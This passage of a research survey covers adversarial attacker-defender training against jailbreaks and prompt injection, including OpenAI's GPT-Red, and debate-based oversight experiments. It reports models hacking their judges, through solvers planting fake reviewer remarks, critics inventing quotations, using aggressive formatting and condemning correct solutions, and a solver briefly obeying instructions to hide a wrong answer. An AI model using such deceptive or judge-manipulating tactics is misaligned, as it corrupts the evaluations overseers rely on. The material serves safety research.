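The proposed remedy is to freeze the original model and train two adapters, one for each role. An adapter is a small set of additional weights, here 0.9% to 3.3% of the model's size. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests from the WildGuardTest set succeeded.

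| Model | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% |

The advantage of separate adapters shrinks as models get larger, then reverses. They did better than Self-RedTeam on all seven measures of safety on harmful prompts at 3B, had mixed results at 7B and did worse on five at 14B. If the advantage comes from avoiding conflict in the shared weights, that conflict seems to harm larger models less.

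The evidence for a stronger attacker is better. Against the original 3B model, the attacker with its own adapter succeeded in 35% of 100 attempts, compared with 18% for Self-RedTeam's attacker. At 7B, the rates were 24% and 9%. Part of the difference at 3B arose because Self-RedTeam's attacker often failed to produce a usable prompt.

La Malfa and colleagues also played each method's attacker against the other's defender. The adapter-trained attackers won 17% of attempts at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's attackers won 6% at both sizes. These rates depend on both the attacker's strength and the defender's weakness, so the tests against the original model are easier to interpret.

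Neither comparison isolates the effect of sharing weights, because Self-RedTeam updates the whole model and the new method updates only adapters. A fairer control would train one adapter for both roles. Training can also collapse with separate adapters. One 7B run with larger adapters was working normally at step 50, but by step 100 the defender complied with only 3.2% of harmless requests in one test.

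### Separate models and a reward that is not zero-sum

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and the defender as two separate models at the same time. Their method, AdvGame, dates from December 2025. They argue that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender, so the two roles should not share weights.

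AdvGame also replaces the zero-sum reward with one that the attacker earns when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. Under a zero-sum reward, the attacker earns the opposite of the defender's reward, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good way to refuse a harmful request.

| Seed prompt | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
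|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe response that deflects the request | Compliance |
| Harmless | Compliance | A deflection |

Gibberish helps neither player reach its goal. The harmless seeds again discourage the defender from refusing everything, since deflecting a harmless request counts against the defender and for the attacker.

AdvGame's judge compares two responses and picks the better one, because language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them one at a time. To train the attacker, the judge compares two attacks, each shown with the response it drew. An attack that changes the seed's intent cannot beat one that preserves it. The training loss has the same form as SPIN's, with the judge's preferred response in place of the human reference. To keep training stable, the attacks and answers are generated by a copy of each model that uses a moving average of its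 recent weights.

The table gives rates of harmful answers for Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak and on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| AdvGame, attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| AdvGame, judge scores answers singly | 14.1% | 30.8% |
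| AdvGame, no moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| AdvGame with GRPO and single scores | 14.9% | 22.3% |

Training the attacker helped, but less than the pairwise judge or the moving average. The GRPO version of AdvGame is the closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate models and new reward. It did much better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak but only slightly better on HarmBench. Most of AdvGame's lead on HarmBench therefore comes from how it judges and updates the models, rather than from separating them.

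When the judge scored answers one at a time, the rewards on validation prompts looked better than with pairwise judging, even though the models did worse on the benchmarks. Paulus and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking. The two reward curves came from different judges, so the benchmarks are the better evidence.

AdvGame did not fully prevent over-refusal. Qwen's compliance with disguised harmless requests fell from 100% to 94.4%, and Llama's fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Llama's compliance was similarly low with Self-RedTeam, at 72.8%.

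### Taking turns

MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues (February 2026), also uses separate models, but their rewards are mostly zero-sum. The defender's reward again combines safety with appropriate refusal, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's plus a term for format. The models train in turns, with one frozen while the other learns. Half the seeds are harmless.

MAGIC reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers on WildGuardTest from 36.5% to 2.3%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it to 25.5%. However, Qwen3Guard judged answers both in training and in this test. The difference was smaller with GPT-4o as judge, where harmful answers to the original HarmBench requests fell from 25.6% to 13.4% with MAGIC and to 19.4% with Self-RedTeam. The strongest adaptive attack still succeeded against the MAGIC defender 54.7% of the time.

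MAGIC's comparison with a frozen attacker had a different result from AdvGame's. In MAGIC, letting the attacker learn made the defender more useful but not safer. A defender trained against a frozen attacker gave harmful answers to 12.7% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 19.8% for the full method, in which the attacker also learns. But it complied with only 81.2% of harmless requests in a separate test, compared with 94.5% for the full method.

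Wen and colleagues also ran cross-play between attackers and defenders on 320 prompts. The attackers improved at first, then the defenders adapted and the results levelled off, which they interpret as an equilibrium. The plateau could equally mean that the attacker had stopped finding new attacks, and the only way to tell would be to train a new attacker against the final defender.

Keeping the two sides evenly matched takes some effort, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that if both models start without preparation, the defender dominates and learns little, because the attacker almost never succeeds. Their method, AdvGRPO, therefore first trains the attacker alone.

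The defender's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% over three runs with this preparation and 32.1% over three runs without it. The unprepared runs varied so widely that the size of the benefit is uncertain. The attacks also narrowed to a few types during training. Two techniques meant to preserve variety did not solve this; both worked on individual words, whereas the lost variety was in overall strategy.

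AdvGRPO also rewards the defender for answering harmless requests helpfully, in a separate part of its reward. Co-training against a 14B attacker instead of a 7B one made a 7B defender safer, but reduced its compliance with disguised harmless requests from 95.6% to 88.8%.

All five studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The table gives the rates of harmful answers, which are not directly comparable between studies.

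| Study | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | – |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9% | – | 31.7% |

The original model's score varies by 20 percentage points between studies, probably because they used different judges and settings, so methods are best compared within a row. The last row omits Self-RedTeam's score because Bullwinkel and colleagues took it from the AdvGame paper.

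### GPT-Red's training loop

In the largest experiment of this kind, *GPT-Red* (July 2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacker with about as much computation as was used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker mainly uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the agent from its user's task.

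The researchers call the method self-play, although the attacker and its defenders are separate models. Each round has seven steps:

1. The system selects a task, which includes a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will appear and what the attack should achieve, and gives the attacker the information it needs.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
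4. Programs and judge models check that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system calculates the rewards. The attacker's depends on reaching its goal, and the defender's depends on resisting the attack and completing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

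The validity check keeps the attacker from winning in ways that no real attacker could. The attacker may change only one tool's response or a few unprotected files, and some tasks also limit the length or format of the change. When the goal is to get a harmful answer rather than to divert an agent, the check rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content, because the defender's answer would add nothing new.

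These checks do not remove every loophole. In tasks where a program decided whether the defender had broken a rule, attackers often found ambiguous cases where the program counted a reasonable answer as a violation. This is reward hacking by the attacker, and a defender trained on such cases could learn to satisfy a faulty check.

Self-RedTeam needs separate harmless prompts to keep the defender from refusing every request. In GPT-Red's prompt-injection tasks, every round already contains a legitimate request, so a defender that refuses to continue fails the task. This game is not zero-sum, because a defender can resist the attack and still do the requested task badly.

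### What the smaller runs found

Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in controlled runs separate from the production run. Most of these runs used a set of tasks in which the defender must keep following high-priority instructions when a later message conflicts with them. The attacker started from an internal model trained only to be helpful, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5 model.

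The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose, then dipped as the defender learned to block its current approach. In cross-play, later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, so they were not just cycling through old approaches. The defender's robustness on separate tests also rose fairly steadily, and ended higher than when it trained against a frozen attacker, even one that could test its drafts on the defender.

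In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse. Training only the attacker, against a fixed defender, also made collapse more likely and produced an attacker that did worse against unfamiliar defenders.

The remedy was to train the attacker against a varied group of defenders, much as AlphaStar's league used varied opponents. If each defender resists different attacks, no single attack works on all of them, and the attacker has to look for each one's weakness. In an early run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. Wallace and colleagues do not give a comparable figure for an attacker trained with one defender, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

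### Results for the production models

The full GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of models up to and including GPT-5.5. In scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 more often than the human contestants had. On ten unfamiliar tasks against a coding agent, it kept finding new attacks after GPT-5.5 had stalled with the same tools.

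OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 learned from the weaker half of a set of attacks, and the researchers kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back some data sets and all of agentic coding. The paper does not describe GPT-Red adapting to GPT-5.6 during this training.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, unseen data sets and agentic coding | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
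| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | Resisted all, after correction of one grading error |
| One category of difficult attacks in chat | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The figures show that GPT-5.6 is much more robust than earlier models, but not how much of the improvement comes from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 is several versions older and differs in many other ways, and OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. A version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks would be a better comparison. The researchers also measured over-refusal, but the paper's main text gives no figure for it.

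The result below 4% comes from tests with the same attacker that supplied the training data. KataGo's defences also worked against the attackers used in training but failed against new ones. Wallace and colleagues do not report a test of an attacker trained from the start against the finished GPT-5.6.

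## Debate before a weaker judge: the Google DeepMind experiment

In most of the attack-and-defence methods, a judge model decides who wins, so its mistakes introduce errors into the training. Debate aims to reduce those mistakes by having a second model show the judge the flaws in the first model's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves.

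### The honesty argument

The original game is zero-sum. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Both debaters can share the same weights, which keeps them equally strong. This matters because a much stronger debater could lie in ways its opponent cannot refute.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who lies gives the opponent an easy way to win, and Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium. They treat the claim as a hypothesis to test for each kind of question and judge.

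One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16. If a debater claims that there are seven, the debate could run as follows:

1. The opponent asks for separate counts for 1–8 and 9–16. The true counts are four and two, so the debater has to lie about at least one of them. It gives four and three.
2. The opponent challenges the count for 9–16. The debater divides its three primes into two for 9–12 and one for 13–16.
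3. The opponent challenges the count for 9–12, which really contains only one prime. The debater claims one in 9–10 and one in 11–12.
4. The opponent challenges the count for 9–10. The debater has to name the prime and chooses 9, and the judge sees that 9 = 3 × 3.

The judge only has to add small numbers and check one possible prime. Doubling the range adds just one step.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from the theory of computation. Let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out. A single model can prove its case on a question q if some answer x passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). If an opponent can reply with y, the answer must pass for every possible reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). If longer questions can have longer debates, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number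 of moves. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that this result does not establish whether models can learn to solve such problems.

Irving and colleagues also describe AlphaZero's self-play as a form of debate. A novice cannot tell whether a move is good, but can watch two strong copies of the program play on from it and count the score. The rules of Go score every finished game correctly, but a debater can fool a judge of arguments.

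The central claim can also fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into very hard sub-claims. The opponent may know that one of them is false but be unable to tell which. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a debater can produce such an argument quickly, but refuting it could take exponentially long.

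*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution that also lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is too fragile. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers on the subject are correct and support it. A debater defends a false claim by reporting that two thirds of the papers do so. Since the claim is false, at most half really do, so the debater must be wrong about at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. If the opponent picks one of the papers the debater counted as support at random, it has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of exposing the lie.

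If the debater instead reports 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single error overturns the result and the chance could be as low as 1/50. The protocol rules out such fragile arguments. Honesty is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. However, the proof assumes the judge answers the last and smallest question correctly.

Early evidence came from a simple experiment by Irving and colleagues. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It correctly identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels. The debaters could not misreport a pixel, and the liar had to commit to one digit in advance. Without that commitment, the judge identified 74.4%.

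Arguments in ordinary language leave more room for deception. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. People can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that devices such as jargon and extra length shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

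### Solver, critic and judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained language models to win debates, which the experiments described above did not do. They wanted to find out whether a judge's verdicts remain useful when a model trains on them for many steps.

The trained model belongs to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which does not change during training. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They have known answers, but in the main debate and single-player runs the researchers used these only to measure results. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

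A round of debate runs as follows:

1. The model, as solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same model, as critic, sees the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both texts and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. The researchers collect eight separate votes.
4. The solver earns r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns 1 − r. With six votes out of eight, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
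5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights. Each training example improves only one of the two turns, so about half of each batch trains the solver and half trains the critic.

The game is constant-sum, apart from penalties for breaking the format or exceeding the critic's word limit. The researchers' single-player baseline is ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge reads the solution without a critique.

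In the 2018 proposal, both debaters choose what to argue for and may agree. Here the critic always earns more reward when the judge rejects the solution, so it can beat a correct solution only by misleading the judge. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie, because the developer keeps only the solver's first answer after training.

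### A small gain at the peak and a larger one afterwards

The table shows the highest accuracy on validation problems under each kind of training.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single player with judge | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Debate with judge | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Single player with true answers | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Kenton and colleagues express the benefit of debate as the share of the gap that it recovers between training with the judge and training with true answers:

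(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This share is quite uncertain because both differences are small. If the true accuracy of debate were at the lower end of its interval, the share would be 23%. The interval is also too narrow, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The single player also did fairly well at its peak, about six percentage points above the judge's own accuracy.

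The two methods differed more after accuracy peaked. The single player's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy under debate levelled off and stayed high. A developer without the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so stable training matters more than a two-point difference at the best checkpoint.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the single-player learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Kenton and colleagues do not report a single-player run slowed down in the same way, so it is harder to tell how much hacking debate prevented and how much it only delayed.

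### What the single player did to the judge

To measure the judge's quality, Kenton and colleagues compared its verdicts with the true answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

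A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and random verdicts have an MCC of about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 5 of the incorrect ones has an MCC of 0.73. If it later accepts 74 correct solutions and 23 incorrect ones, its MCC drops to 0.17. Its accuracy drops only from 90% to 76%, which would make the damage look much smaller.

The researchers define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC. It could also decline because the solver's remaining mistakes become harder to spot. In the single-player runs, however, reward rose as accuracy fell, and the solutions show how the model misled the judge.

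The single player learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also inserted comments that imitated the judge or the absent critic, called Bob in the solver's prompt. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

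In one example, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of earlier letters. It added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the answer.

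But letter 9 could arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent, which gives k + 2 possibilities. Summing over all sets of remaining letters gives 7 · 2⁶ + 2 · 2⁷ = 704.

Tricks like these transfer easily between problems. When the model trained on true answers, its reward was much higher on training problems than on validation problems. The difference was much smaller when it trained with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a solver can exploit the same judge errors on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. Even a few problems that the solver can win by hacking might therefore change its behaviour on many others.

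Kenton and colleagues state that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this without debate by training models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The extent of the hacking depended on how well the judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones, but did not clearly depend on the gap between judge and model. Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model, so the study provides little evidence about much weaker judges.

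### What the critic learned, and where progress stopped

Under debate, the solver still took shortcuts but did not develop the same hacking behaviour. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. In one problem, the solver found a minimum by using a boundary value for a sum of three positive numbers. The critic explained, in fewer than 100 words, that with that value the corresponding cubic equation would have only one real root, although the problem required three. The judge correctly rejected the solution.

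The critic also raised trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. One of the critic's prompts was an instruction to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training, but rarely by the end. Another prompt was an instruction to argue against the solver, and the critic's final behaviour was the same under both.

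To check whether the solver and critic were still improving, the researchers tested each solver checkpoint against critics from the same point in training, 5% of the run earlier, and 5% later. Later solvers did better against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a given solver until about 25%. After those points, neither trend was consistent.

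Validation accuracy also levelled off at about 40%, so both roles probably stopped improving rather than kept improving at the same rate. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling. Comparing checkpoints only 5% apart could miss a longer cycle, but the steady accuracy makes a harmful one unlikely.

The judge may be one reason debate fell short of the accuracy reached with true answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and used true answers to reward the critic. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when its reward depended on its own verdict, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training also depends on the ability to spot errors, and helps only when the critic is better at this than the judge.

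### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The single player hacked this judge faster than it hacked the standard one. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the solver answer the critique slowed it further. With this rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as in ordinary debate before the standard judge. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

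The extra round improved the judge's verdicts even though the debaters used dishonest or aggressive tactics. The critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In its rebuttals, the solver used bold type and capital letters and made accusations against the critic. The critic easily swayed the judge when there was no rebuttal, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when there was one. Kenton and colleagues regard this as tentative support for longer debates.

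Another experiment tested whether the reward could override harmful instructions. The solver's prompt included instructions to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake from the judge. Early in training the solver complied, and one solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It later ignored the instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

This recovery also happened without a critic, so it came from the judge's reward, not specifically from debate. Debate again gave a higher peak and a more reliable judge. When the critic also had a misleading prompt and the judge was weakened, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver still reached roughly its usual peak. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test, and they did not try it on a model that had learned misaligned behaviour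 in earlier training.

### Variants that did not help

The researchers tried four other ways to protect the judge, two without a critic and two with one. None did better than the single-player baseline.

| Variant | Result compared with the single player |
|---|---|
| The judge picks the better of two solutions | Faster hacking |
| The solver writes short, numbered steps | Lower peak and faster decline |
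| Debate that allows draws | Similar or worse |
| Debate with a frozen critic | Similar or worse |

Pairwise comparison was one of the most useful parts of AdvGame, the attack-and-defence method described in the previous section. In this experiment, however, the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and the solver learned those preferences more efficiently from comparisons. The numbered steps were meant to make checking easier, but they may have made it harder for the solver to reason well.

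Kenton and colleagues conclude from the last result that the critic must learn alongside the solver. This is plausible, since a solver could learn to get around a fixed critic just as it does with a fixed judge. But the experiments with draws and frozen critics were preliminary, and the paper gives no figures for them.

### The critic wins by hacking unless its words are limited

All the successful debate runs limited the length of the critique, most of them to 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic lost reward in proportion to how far it exceeded the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. If the critic almost always wins, the solver has little to learn from.

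Kenton and colleagues warn that debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless the developer restricts them. The order of play favours the critic, which can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution for a supposedly catastrophic flaw. At 150 words it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

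Debate therefore moved much of the hacking from the solver, which the developer keeps, to the critic, which the developer discards. This is useful as long as the critic's tricks do not decide too many verdicts. The word limit helps because neither player can manipulate the word count, but it does not make a short critique honest. It also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake, so some errors may go unnoticed.

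The researchers balanced the game on problems with known answers, where they could see whether a setting kept the solver accurate. Without known answers, a developer could still notice a critic that wins almost every time, but it would be much harder to detect one that misleads the judge on a third of the problems.

### How far the result extends

Mathematics suits debate because a critic can point to a specific step and the judge can check it. A persuasive but mistaken argument about values or open-ended research may be much harder to expose. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether debate extends to tasks without clear answers.

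Even in mathematics, the experiment tested only part of the original idea. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end with the right answer, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself even after the critic finds a flaw. This removes some of the expected advantage of debate, which was to reduce a large dispute to one small question that the judge could settle. Most runs also had only one critique, which corresponds to the two-turn formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) rather than the long debates in the PSPACE result.

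The solver and the judge were both Gemini models with similar designs and training data, and the gap in ability was modest. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems, and the best trained model could solve 77.3%. A person supervising a superhuman model would face a much larger gap and might make different kinds of errors. Kenton and colleagues respond that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make similar models a realistic test.

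Debate also takes more training steps to reach its peak, and the two roles may interfere with each other because they share weights. Separate weights would avoid that but double the memory required.

For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a stronger judge to measure the results. This would show whether debate keeps the weaker judge's verdicts close to the stronger judge's, but it would not reveal errors that both judges make.

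## Debate experiments with weaker or contrary results

Before the DeepMind experiment, the main evidence for debate training came from reading comprehension. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to debate a copy of itself about short stories, with each debater defending an assigned answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Self-play raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy, in which one model argues before the judge without an opponent, produced no such gain. But rebuttal seemed to contribute little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading speeches by two models that had not seen each other's arguments.

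Hiding the story from the judge favours debate, because a debater who quotes it tells the judge something new. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used the same kind of task to evolve debating instructions without changing the models. Instructions selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as instructions selected for helping the judge find the truth. In one example run, though, deceptive instructions overtook rational ones in the last 2 of 20 generations. In most of the 2026 experiments, the judge sees everything the debaters see, so a critic can help only by improving how the judge checks the answer.

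### A better solver and a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. Copies of Qwen3-30B played solver and critic, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged. In one form of debate, the solver gave a solution and the critic gave a single critique. In the other, the solver replied to the critique and the critic then spoke last.

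The solver's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true answers. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, these differences disappeared, probably because the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

In the four-turn debates, however, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, which left the solver with nothing to rebut, and then to call it wrong in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The stronger judge also rejected more correct solutions over time,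 but the change was slower and smaller.

As in the DeepMind experiment, the critic gained from every rejection, deserved or not. It could also write a few hundred words per turn, several times the limit that restrained the DeepMind critic. In DeepMind's three-turn debates, the solver spoke last, and the extra turn helped a weak judge. Neither team compared the two speaking orders directly, but the contrast suggests that whether an extra turn helps or harms depends on who gets it.

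The solver could still improve because the algorithm compared the solver's attempts at the same problem with each other, much as GRPO does but without dividing by the standard deviation. A general rise in rejections therefore cancelled out. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, and the critic's tactics change the judge's acceptance rates as follows.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Average reward | Advantage of a correct solution |
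|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 40% | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| Late in training | 20% | 5% | 0.125 | +0.075 |

The judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 57.5%, and the training signal shrinks to less than a third of its original size. But correct solutions still receive more reward than incorrect ones, so training still favours them. The signal disappears only when the judge accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often, for example when it rejects everything.

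The experiment is weak evidence for debate's advantage over training without a critic. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline's. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of MATH and that a 768-token limit on its reasoning artificially lowered its performance. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to fit solutions within that limit. The evidence for the critic's behaviour is stronger, since it appeared with both judges.

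### Selection instead of training

Debate training is expensive, and its results depend on many settings. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated it with best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged, so the researchers could strengthen the solver and the critic separately.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then had to say whether the solution was correct. The probability it gave to "yes" was the score J(a, c) for solution a and critique c. An ideal critic picks the critique with the lowest score, and an ideal solver picks the solution that survives its worst critique best:

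max over a of [min over c of J(a, c)].

Here is a small example with three critiques per solution.

| Solution | Score without a critique | Scores with each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| B (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| C (correct) | 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Without a critic, the judge prefers A to C. An ordinary critic, represented by the average, makes C win, and a stronger critic adds nothing. Between B and C, only one critique exposes the error in B, so B still wins on average. C wins only if the critic looks for the most damaging critique.

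Best-of-n selection moves only part of the way towards these extremes. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the probability of selecting the solution ranked k is (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected.

Arcadia Alignment applied the method to 28 difficult questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Selecting answers by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming questions, it lowered accuracy while the judge's score kept rising, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding a critic prevented the decline in programming and raised accuracy on the proofs. A rebuttal helped further with programming and the puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where letting the solver reason at greater length worked better than debate.

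Arcadia Alignment strengthened the critic by selecting the most damaging of ten critiques, but this did not measurably change average accuracy on any of the three tasks. Heavier selection also makes the estimates noisier, which could hide a small benefit, so Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that a stronger critic is useless. On five of the ten programming questions, accuracy rose when selection favoured critiques with a working counterexample. On another question, even the strongest critic could not find a working counterexample, and selection made the result worse.

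The judge accepted one of these counterexamples even though it contained an arithmetic error. A wrong program used the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1) for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. A weak critique found no case where the formula failed, and the judge's score was 0.59. A stronger critique tried N = 2 and M = 1, where the formula gives 6, and the score fell to 0. This critique was right that the formula failed, but it gave the true value as 4 instead of 5. From the center, the walker reaches one end in one step, returns in one, and needs three more on average to reach the other end.

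### Why an untrained critic was enough in one study but not the other

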